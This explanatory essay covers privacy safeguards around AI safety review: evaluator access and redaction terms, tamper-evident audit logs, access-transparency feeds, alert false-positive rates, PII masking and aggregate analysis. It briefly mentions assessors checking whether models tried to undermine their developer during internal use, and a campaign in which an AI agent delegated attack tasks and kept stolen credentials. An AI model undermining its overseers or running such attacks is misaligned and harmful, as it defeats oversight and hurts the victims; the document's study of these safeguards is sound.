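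An evaluator who sees only the transcripts a company selects can't judge the rest. But each evaluator with wide access is another person who could leak a trace, accept a bribe or lose a laptop.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, before METR had staff inside any of them. This was during a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

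Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They work in Anthropic's offices, on equipment it supplies.

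Money could give evaluators a reason to be lenient with a company. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept payment for its risk assessments. AI companies do give it free access to their models.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings before publication, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). This kind of redaction removes a company's secrets from a report rather than masking personal details.

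Two METR reports from that autumn show how the terms worked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The three reviewers did not have the new access and based their work only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

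The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

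METR probably learned far more under the new terms, but its readers have to take more on trust. Deeper access puts more of a company's secrets into the evaluator's draft, so the company has more to cut. The right to describe the cuts is valuable because it at least lets readers tell which conclusions have published evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors in September 2026. One is that assessors should give the company time to fix a problem before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

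OpenAI gives each assessor access to what its evaluation requires, which is much closer to least privilege than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask assessors to delay publication.

The terms below come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those for the other three come from the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

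| Assessor at OpenAI | What it can see | Terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |
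| METR | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI; raw reasoning traces; selected tests; many transcripts from earlier training and test runs | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no published results about internal-only models |

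Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has several controls against insider threats. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. They work on site, on devices that OpenAI provides, and their access lasts six weeks from early December. This is a form of just-in-time access, though the evaluators can presumably read a great deal in that time.

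Most of the transcripts that Transluce and METR will read at OpenAI come from training and testing, so reading them should expose fewer customers than searching live conversations would. Apollo will also look for models that tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use, so its staff may see the work of OpenAI employees, including any confidential plans or personal messages those employees pasted into conversations.

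Apollo's agreement also bars its evaluators from publishing information from talks with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects employees and the company from being misquoted on casual remarks, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that might embarrass it.

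OpenAI decides on redactions in reports about its own conduct, which is a conflict of interest. Transluce can appeal those decisions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least one group outside the company's management can compare the two versions. Transluce will also publish which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

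Redaction terms control only what evaluators publish officially, so they don't stop someone who has read a raw trace from describing it to a friend at a rival lab. METR tries to prevent such slips among its own staff. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename and has researchers use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the display outside a conference room, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a model, which narrows down which models it does have access to.

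An evaluator's own computers are another weak point. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders earlier that year. In March, someone stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. Having evaluators work on the AI company's devices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, should reduce the number of reasoning traces that end up on evaluators' own systems.

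### When limits also restrict scrutiny

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers criticised the arrangement at OpenAI because it is narrower than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary invitation to them, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

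By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

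Protecting users' privacy would be a good reason to hide names and customers' conversations from Apollo, but not, by itself, to confine Apollo to one part of one model's training. If Meinke's description is accurate, trade secrets or practical difficulties are more likely explanations for that limit than privacy.

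## What can an audit trail catch?

An *audit trail* records who opened what, when and for what stated reason. Access limits and second approvals act before anyone reads a transcript, but an audit trail usually helps only afterward. It can expose a reviewer who looked up an ex-partner, but it is much weaker against one who sells a transcript the company assigned to them.

### What a useful entry records

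In the Brantwick example, a reviewer opens a flagged transcript to see whether an AI agent used a password without permission. For an auditor to assess that access a year later, without asking the reviewer or reading the transcript, the audit trail entry would need roughly these fields.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Employee 0417, using their own login | Who opened it, which a shared login would hide |
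| Item | Transcript 88213, with the raw reasoning trace | Whether the reviewer opened more than the case required |
| Action | Opened from the queue | Whether the reviewer searched, exported or revealed a name |
| Time | Opened 10:14, closed 10:31 | Whether the reviewer was on shift, or came back after closing the case |
| Reason | Case 5520, unauthorised access | Whether the case existed and was still open |
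| Approval | None required | Who else agreed, if the rules demanded it |

A case number is a better reason than a typed explanation because software can compare it with the list of open cases. In the Norwegian hospital system described earlier, many staff gave standard or uninformative reasons, which left auditors little to check.

The log also becomes a sensitive record. If a reviewer searches for her ex-husband and the log stores his name, everyone who audits the log learns that he uses the chatbot. Account and case numbers are safer than names, and the log doesn't have to include text from the conversation.

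### How a log reveals tampering

Someone who misuses their access may try to remove the evidence, and an engineer who maintains the company's systems may be able to. A *tamper-evident log* lets other people detect that an entry was changed, though it doesn't prevent the change.

The method uses *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. The same entry always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a false entry with the same hash as a true one.

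Take a log with four entries, each recording one view of a transcript. The software hashes the entries to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, called the *root*, remains:

- H12 = hash(H1, H2)
- H34 = hash(H3, H4)
- root = hash(H12, H34)

This structure is a *Merkle tree*. The company signs the root together with the number of entries and gives the signed copy to outsiders. Cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calls this signed copy a checkpoint in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*.

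Suppose entry 3 shows that a reviewer searched for her ex-husband, and a friend who runs the log changes the entry to show an ordinary assignment from the queue. The change alters H3, which alters H34, which alters the root. Anyone who kept the old checkpoint can see that the new root doesn't match it.

A customer can check one entry without downloading the others. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the company sends the customer the entry along with H4 and H12. The customer hashes the entry to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, and combines H12 with H34 to get a root. If this root matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. This *inclusion proof* stays short as the log grows, and a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

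A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the customer saved a checkpoint with root H12 when the log had two entries. Now the log has four entries, and the company sends H34. The customer combines H12 with H34 and compares the result with the new root. If the company had deleted or rewritten either of the first two entries, the result wouldn't match the new root.

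A dishonest company could still keep two logs and show them to different people. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a defence in which outside organisations, called witnesses, also sign each checkpoint after confirming it is consistent with the earlier ones they have seen. The company would then need several witnesses to collude.

Neither kind of proof shows that the company logged every view. If an engineer reads a transcript through a database tool that doesn't write to the log, there is no entry to hash, and every proof is still valid. An entry can also be false from the start. *Transparency Logs*, by Transparency.dev, warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs," so someone who understands the entries has to read them promptly. The article compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras that nobody is watching. The recording may help identify a thief after the goods are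 gone.

Permanent entries also create a privacy problem. Valsorda built a service for looking up encryption keys by email address, and the first version of its log made every user's address public. He replaced the addresses with scrambled values that only the operator can produce but anyone can verify. If a user asks to leave, the entry has to stay, but the operator can stop supplying the value that connects it to that person. An AI company that let outsiders inspect a log of its reviewers' activity would need similar protection for users and staff.

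### What Anthropic's customers can see

Anthropic's Access Transparency does some of this for businesses that use its API. Suppose Brantwick's agent ran on the Claude API and Brantwick had the service. When a reviewer opened one of the agent's messages, Anthropic would send Brantwick an event with the time of the view, the message's identifier, the team involved and a reason code. Brantwick's software would have received the same identifier with the reply. If Brantwick had saved that identifier, it could find the exact message the reviewer saw and change the exposed password.

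The event might not arrive for two business days, so Brantwick might not learn about a Friday evening view until Tuesday. Anthropic warns customers against using the feed for real-time alerts.

Besides its reason codes for safety review and incident response, Anthropic has one for keeping content beyond the normal storage period for a policy investigation and another for keeping it as evidence for a child safety report. The customer also receives an event each time Anthropic preserves content for either reason, even if the content was under a customer-managed key.

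Anthropic previously told customers that a message was preserved only after a person had viewed it. Under the current rules, an automated system can also trigger preservation, so a preservation event no longer means that a person has viewed the message.

Anthropic withholds employees' names, so the customer can't tell six views by one person from six views by six people on the same team. Only Anthropic can notice a reviewer who keeps returning to one company's messages, but the customer is better placed to notice an odd choice of whose messages to read. If staff had viewed the finance director's messages five times and nobody else's, and the messages contained nothing dangerous, Brantwick would have good reason to ask why.

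Anthropic has also begun testing a tamper-evident log for each organisation. Customers can check the inclusion and consistency proofs on their own computers, so Anthropic couldn't quietly delete an embarrassing event after a customer had saved a checkpoint that included it. According to Transparency.dev, an ordinary log can't prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so a careful user has to download the whole log. Because each customer has a separate log, Brantwick could do that without receiving other companies' events.

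Anthropic states that its internal tools that can reach covered content log an event at each view, and that an empty feed means no human at the company has viewed the customer's content. This is true only if the log covers every such tool and all of them are working. A customer can't confirm either condition from outside.

The service doesn't cover most people who use Claude, because it excludes the consumer plans and the Team and Enterprise chat products. It also excludes Anthropic's Cowork agent, Claude in Chrome, files and batches of requests sent through the API, and Claude models used through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A company that builds a product on Claude for outside users can't turn the service on either.

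Notifying everyone promptly could warn someone planning an attack that investigators are looking at them. Delaying the notices by several months would address much of that concern.

### How Google's records differ

Google's service, also called Access Transparency, gives customers more information about the person who opened their data, according to *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. An entry gives the person's job family and employer, the country where they normally work and the country they were in at the time, but not their name. It can also give the support case number and, for customers who use Access Approval, the request they approved. The employer field would be especially useful to a customer worried about contractors, since it could show that someone from an outsourcing firm had opened a file.

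| | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| How a customer gets it | On request, if eligible | On by default |
| Who opened the data | Team | Job family, employer and countries |
| Reasons for access | Safety review; incident affecting the customer | Customer support; Google's own maintenance; legal demand; security or abuse review; response to an outage |
| What an entry establishes | Someone viewed a given message | Someone used access that may have included customer data |

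Google explains that a log entry marked as a data read shows that an administrator had permission to reach customer data, but does not confirm that they did. A customer who counts these entries may therefore overestimate how much Google's staff have read.

Google also assigns the same identifier to every access made under the same justification, so a customer can see if one support case led to 40 accesses and ask whether the problem required that many. The logs cover AI systems as well as people, and the job title "Support Agent" means the actor was an AI system.

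Speed is another difference. When Google first tested the service, customers received entries in near real time, according to eWeek's *New ‘Transparency’ Logs Tell Customers When Google Accesses Cloud Data*.

Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases where Google doesn't log access for the customer: when the law forbids Google to notify the customer, when the customer has granted a Google employee access directly, and when standard automated systems process the data. An empty log therefore doesn't rule out a secret legal demand. Anthropic lists no exception for gag orders, but a court could presumably still impose one.

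Google's coverage of AI products is broader than Anthropic's, though uneven. In certain business and education editions of Workspace, Google records staff access to Gemini prompts and responses. According to Google's *Enable Access Transparency*, the service also covers Gemini Enterprise if customers avoid global data stores. Anthropic excludes office products of this kind. But for Google's platform for building AI agents, its *Supported services* warns that staff access "isn't always logged". This gap matters because agent transcripts can be the most revealing of all, as Brantwick's was.

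### A log that stopped without anyone noticing

OpenAI lost about three months of records from the audit log that let API customers see changes to their own accounts, such as a new member, a deleted project or a new access key. That log did not record OpenAI staff reading conversations, but a log of staff access could lose records in the same way.

In November 2025, OpenAI split a large piece of software into several smaller services. Engineers misconfigured a variable in one of them, and that service stopped publishing its audit records. A second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the problem. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of records, so it learned of the loss from customers on 19 February 2026. Engineers then fixed the fault in just over two hours.

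OpenAI began rebuilding many of the missing entries from other data, but it could not recover who had made each change or the internet address they had used. For six of the 18 affected types of event, it could restore only the latest update to each item. A customer investigating a suspicious key from December might find a record of its creation that doesn't show who created it.

A Merkle tree would not have prevented this, because it protects only the entries it receives. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also recording in a second place who made each change.

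Customers presumably noticed this failure because they knew what they had changed and could see that the record was missing. With Access Transparency, customers don't know when Anthropic's staff have opened something, so they couldn't tell a broken log from a week without any views.

The company therefore has to test the log from inside. It could have an employee open an invented transcript every day and check that the event appears. A stronger design would keep each transcript closed until the log has accepted an entry for the access. Valsorda's service similarly withholds a new encryption key from people who look it up until the log has accepted the key's entry. In AI review, a fault in the log would then also stop reviewers from opening transcripts that contain urgent threats, so the company would need emergency access with a separate record.

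### Why most alerts are false

A complete log is too long for people to read, so companies use software to flag suspicious entries. Because improper access is rare, even a detector that seems accurate produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose reviewers open 100,000 transcripts, 20 of them improperly, and a detector flags 90% of improper views and 1% of proper ones. It would flag 18 of the 20 improper views and about 1,000 of the 99,980 proper ones, so only about 1.8% of alerts would be real offences. If each alert took ten minutes to check, auditors would spend about 170 hours to find 18 improper views.

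The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the share of offenders the detector catches.

| Proper views wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18 | About 100 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 18 | About 10 | 64% |

Test results can hide this problem. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, tested detectors on 500 sessions in which staff opened patients' records at several linked hospitals and clinics. The sessions were simulated because organisations seldom share real logs. A set of simple rules, based on signs such as access at odd hours by someone from another provider, caught all 99 planted anomalies, and about 85% of its alerts were correct.

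But almost a fifth of those sessions were anomalies, and the rules wrongly flagged roughly 4% of the ordinary ones. If 20 out of 100,000 views were improper, the same error rate would produce more than 4,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in 200 would be genuine. Real misuse would probably also be harder to recognise than anomalies planted for a test.

Hospital auditors can face hundreds of alerts a day. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses 56 working days of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Staff opened patients' records about 192,000 times a day, with each pairing of an employee and a patient counted once. The hospital's software raised an alert if the employee and patient shared a surname, an address or a department, or lived within half a mile of each other. It raised about 460 alerts a day, and the researchers describe the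 vast majority of such alerts as false positives. In their main test, they assumed that auditors could examine 50 a day, about one in nine.

An AI company could reduce the problem by focusing its audits on the riskiest actions. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 views began with a search for a named person, and these included 10 of the 20 improper ones. The same detector would raise about 9 true alerts and 20 false ones among these views. Nearly a third of the alerts would be genuine, because misuse is more common in this group. Auditors would miss the other 10 improper views unless they also checked some of the remaining log at random.

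### Looking for a work reason

Auditors can also check which views have an innocent explanation. Fabbri and LeFevre tested this in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), using a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff.

Their software looked for a connection between the employee and the patient elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. A nurse who works with Dr Dave is connected to her through him. The software worked out who usually works together from which staff opened the same patients' records.

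The combined method explained more than 94% of accesses on the test day, in large part because it counted an access as explained if the same employee had opened the same record before. Among first accesses, the basic explanations (an appointment, a hospital visit or a document written by that employee) covered only 11%. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records, and information about who worked together, raised this to 73%, but the software then also explained more of the fake accesses that the researchers had mixed in as a test.

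The repeat-visit rule could excuse a persistent snooper. If someone opened a neighbour's record without a reason on Monday, that visit would appear to explain their opening it again on Tuesday. A safer rule would accept a repeat visit only if the first visit had its own explanation.

The fake accesses were also easier to spot than real misuse, because Fabbri and LeFevre paired staff and patients at random and most pairs had no connection. Real snoopers often look up colleagues, whose records may have genuine links to the same department. At Michigan's scale, auditors would have 225,000 accesses to review each week if even 5% were left unexplained.

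AI companies could explain staff access to records more easily than hospitals could. A safety reviewer who works through a queue should open a transcript only after the system has assigned it, and software can check that each view is linked to a flag, a case and an assignment. Almost every proper view should pass, so the company should immediately ask about any that fails. Investigators and engineers need more flexible rules, because a search may legitimately lead from one account to many others.

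### Do warnings stop people from looking again?

Warning hospital staff promptly after they are caught snooping appears to stop many of them from doing it again. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 medical staff at a large academic hospital. The hospital's monitoring system had caught each of them opening a patient's record without permission between January and July 2018.

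The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access to tell them that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that doing so violated privacy. The other 225 received no email. To keep the comparison fair, the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
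| Further improper views | 4 | 326 |

That is a 95% reduction in the share who reoffended. All four repeat views in the warned group, and 313 of the 326 in the other group, involved the same patient as the first view. These staff mostly kept looking up particular people, probably people they knew. Fabbri and LeFevre's repeat-visit rule would have classified nearly all of those later views as normal.

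The published article's title page and text describe the trial as nonrandomised, but its methods section states that the hospital selected the warned staff at random. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, also describes it as randomised. The article's paragraph on statistics mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to this trial and looks like text left over from another paper.

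The trial's lead sponsor was Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The *JAMA Network Open* article on the trial lists one of its three authors, Nick Culbertson, as Protenus' chief executive and co-founder. The difference between the groups is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

The trial also included only people the system had already caught. It can't show how many others went undetected, or whether the warned staff found another way to get the same information.

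The emails probably worked because they told staff the hospital was watching. A survey of 303 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, found that staff were more likely to intend to follow the rules if they thought punishment was certain or severe. The survey measured intentions, which people may not act on, but its findings fit the trial, in which the warned staff mostly stopped even though the hospital punished nobody for months.

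Warnings can also appear before someone opens a record, but they may put off honest staff. At Vanderbilt, 18.6% of users who received a pop-up warning gave up on opening the record. That figure may include both snoopers and people with a good reason to look. Yan and colleagues counted these departures against the warnings and calculated when a warning was still worthwhile. In their model, well-chosen warnings improved the auditor's expected results by 16% if auditors could check 30 alerts a day and by 77% if they could check 70. Those gains depend on scores an expert assigned to caught and missed offences, so they don't measure how much snooping the warnings prevented. In AI review, an honest person who gives up might leave a conversation that reveals a real threat unread.

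### When reading strangers' conversations is the job

Hospital monitoring relies on most staff having no reason to open most patients' records. AI reviewers read strangers' conversations as part of their job, and some of those conversations are intimate or violent, so reading many conversations, or ones on these subjects, is not suspicious by itself.

A personal connection between a reviewer and a user could be a better clue to snooping than one between a doctor and a patient. A doctor in a small town will often treat neighbours, but a reviewer in a large company should almost never know the person behind a randomly assigned transcript. These connections may be harder to detect, though, because an AI company may know only a user's email address, while a hospital holds the addresses of both its patients and its staff. Gathering more information about users just to compare them with reviewers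 would create a new privacy risk.

| What the reviewer does | What the log shows | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an ex-partner by name | A search with no open case | Yes |
| Invents a case, then searches | A case with no flag or complaint behind it | Yes, if someone checks how the case began |
| Returns to a transcript out of curiosity | A view after the case closed | Yes |
| Photographs an assigned transcript to sell it | An ordinary view | No |
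| Dismisses a friend's valid flag | An ordinary decision | Only if another reviewer judges the case again |
| Reads transcripts through an unlogged tool | Nothing | No |

The email warning would suit the first and third cases, where the reviewer is probably curious and may be embarrassed to learn that someone noticed. It would be a poor response to suspected bribery, because it would alert the reviewer and whoever is paying them to the investigation. Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah, and he left the country the next day. If a reviewer has opened many strangers' accounts without a case, the company should preserve the evidence and remove their access before sending any message.

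The log for an assigned transcript becomes useful once a leak is discovered. If a newspaper printed the price Brantwick planned to pay for Oxcombe, the AI company could check who had opened the transcript. If the log listed only two people, investigators would have somewhere to start, although the leak could equally have come from Brantwick. But if one of the two had pasted the passage into a team's Slack channel to ask for advice, anyone in the channel could be the source, and the log of transcript views would not show who had read the passage there.

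## Can conversations be checked without staff reading them?

An audit trail can show who opened the Brantwick transcript, but by then that person may already know the takeover price. A company can prevent more of the harm by showing reviewers less, or by having software check conversations that no employee opens. It can mask identifying details, study conversations only in large groups, run automated checks on text that the customer keeps, or process the text on hardware designed to prevent its operators from reading it.

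### Masking names and numbers

In April, OpenAI (2026) released a downloadable version of Privacy Filter, the small model it uses on Project Lily's conversations. The accompanying model card describes how well the filter works and where it fails. OpenAI has also tuned a version for internal use, so the published scores may not match those of the filter the contractors depend on.

The filter looks for eight kinds of private detail: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token, it estimates the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means "not private". The other 32 combine the eight kinds of detail with four positions, because a token can begin a detail, continue it, end it or be the whole of it. In "Priya Shah lives at 9 Elm Road", "Priya"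 should get the label for the start of a name and "Shah" the label for the end of one.

The filter scores whole sequences of labels and picks the best one that obeys the labelling rules, because choosing the most likely label for each token separately could produce nonsense, such as a name that ends without starting. Software then replaces each labelled stretch with a placeholder, so the reviewer can read that a private person lives at a private address without seeing the name or the address.

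OpenAI's main benchmark for the filter is a large set of invented text in several languages. After OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels, the filter found 98% of the private tokens, and about 97% of what it masked was private. If conversations each contained 20 identifying details and the filter caught each detail independently 98% of the time, about a third of the conversations would still reveal at least one.

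The filter did much worse on invented medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to what people confide in a chatbot. It found 80% of the private tokens, and only 41% of what it masked counted as private. OpenAI blames part of this on the dataset, in which only the writer's own details are labeled private and some account numbers are unusual. Further training on a tenth of the dataset raised both figures to 96%. A company could tune the filter on its users' real conversations in the same way, but a person or a program would first have to read them and mark the private details.

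OpenAI also tested how much the filter relies on clues such as "my home number is". The table shows the share of private tokens the filter found in short invented sentences.

| Detail | Clue before it | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Password or other secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

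OpenAI wrote these simple test sentences to find weaknesses, so the rates probably overstate how often the filter misses things in ordinary text. But when a user gave an account number a nickname and revealed the number later, the filter became more likely to miss it as the distance between the two grew, which is a problem for long agent transcripts.

The filter also gives people less protection in some languages. When a clue preceded the private tokens, it found 96% of them in English but only 72% to 82% in 11 other languages. OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

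Even if Privacy Filter worked perfectly, a reviewer could still read much of the Brantwick transcript. The filter would remove the finance director's name and the password, and perhaps the dates of the hospital visits. It has no category for illnesses, company names or business plans, so the reviewer would still see that Brantwick intends to buy Oxcombe, and at what price. OpenAI designed the filter to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person, which is useful to a contractor judging whether a reply was helpful but doesn't prevent insider trading.

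### Recognising people without their names

Removing names doesn't make text anonymous if the remaining facts fit only one person. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a date of birth, a sex and a five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Privacy Filter is meant to mask the date of birth and the address, but a conversation usually contains many other facts.

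Language models have made these facts easier to exploit. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as each user's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the model could still infer many attributes after a commercial tool had anonymised the comments.

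Language models can sometimes identify a person, which goes well beyond inferring that they live in Melbourne. Tianshi Li showed this in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), using interviews with scientists about their use of AI that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li took 24 interviews that described particular pieces of research and used widely available models with web search to link six of them to specific published works, and so to their authors. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work. The same would be true of a lawyer discussing a reported case or a founder describing a product.

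Redaction protects users best against a reviewer who isn't trying to identify anyone. It prevents accidental recognition, and it makes bulk theft less valuable because the thief has to identify the user in each conversation separately. It does much less against someone who is looking for a particular person and already knows a few facts to match against the text.

Masking more text would help, but at some point the reviewer can no longer do the job. If masking reduces a threat to "a school" in "a town", the reviewer can't tell whether it came from a novelist or from someone who named the building and the day.

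### Studying groups instead of conversations

Some questions don't concern any one person, such as whether people have begun using a model for a new kind of fraud. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to answer them without having analysts read conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe how it works in *Clio* (2024):

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and extracts a few facts, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
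2. Software converts each short description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions with similar numbers.
3. Another Claude model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a Claude model checks the remaining summaries before an analyst sees them.

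The minimum group size matters because a group's description can identify one person. "Cello teachers in small Alaskan towns who are getting divorced" contains no name, but the group might have only one member.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. They also had Claude grade the text at each stage for private details, which became steadily rarer and were nearly absent by the end. This is encouraging, but Claude models wrote the summaries, screened them and graded the result, so all three steps might miss the same kind of detail.

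A minimum group size also assumes that the accounts belong to different, unrelated people. If one person controls most of the accounts in a group, the others are much less protected than they would be among unrelated people. Neither the minimum nor the screening puts a mathematical limit on what the summaries could reveal.

*Differential privacy* does give such a limit. Imagine running the analysis twice, once on a full set of conversations (*D*) and once on the same set without yours (*D′*). The method is differentially private if, for every possible result,

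P(result from *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *D′*)

and the same holds with the two sets swapped. Here ε is a number that the analyst chooses, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including your conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1 times, so a person studying the result could learn almost nothing about whether you were in it. Many practical methods also permit a very small chance of exceeding the limit.

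Researchers at Google applied this to chatbot conversations in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They add random noise when grouping the conversations, extract keywords from each one, count the keywords with more noise, and keep only the common ones. A language model then writes each group's summary from those keywords without seeing any conversation. If only one person mentions an unusual illness, it is very unlikely to be among the keywords kept. But if the privacy guarantee covers single conversations, it is much weaker for someone who has had 50 on the same subject.

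Noise also hides small groups, which is the main reason aggregate analysis can't replace safety review. A method that limits what anyone can learn about one person will also hide one person planning an attack. Aggregate analysis is better at finding patterns across accounts. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although the individual conversations looked harmless. To act on that finding, Anthropic had to trace the group back to particular accounts, which gave up some of the privacy that the grouping had provided.

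### Checking text that the customer keeps

Under zero data retention, staff usually have no stored conversations to read, but some features still store data. Anthropic keeps documents uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, regardless of the customer's retention agreement. OpenAI may hold encrypted working data from a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text again.

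A *customer-managed key* is an alternative for customers who need the provider to store data. The customer controls the encryption key, and withdrawing it makes the provider's stored copies unreadable. OpenAI offers this for stored business content, according to its *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. The key doesn't protect text while a model is processing it, because the model needs the text unencrypted. While the key is active, the provider needs other controls to ensure that only software, not an engineer, can use it to decrypt the text.

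Zero data retention makes misuse harder to detect because a provider can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in a campaign like this could look like routine technical work on its own.

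Anthropic gave this as the reason for its 30-day storage rule, which now covers versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Mythos. Storage also helps Anthropic notice when criminals are using a business customer's stolen login. Many customers accepted the reasoning but found the models difficult to use under the rule, particularly in regulated industries.

OpenAI previewed a different approach on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related requests together while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. If Brantwick's agent ran on this system, the process would go roughly as follows:

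1. Brantwick keeps the agent's prompts and replies in its own cloud storage.
2. OpenAI's automated system reads them together and detects possible unauthorised access.
3. Brantwick receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
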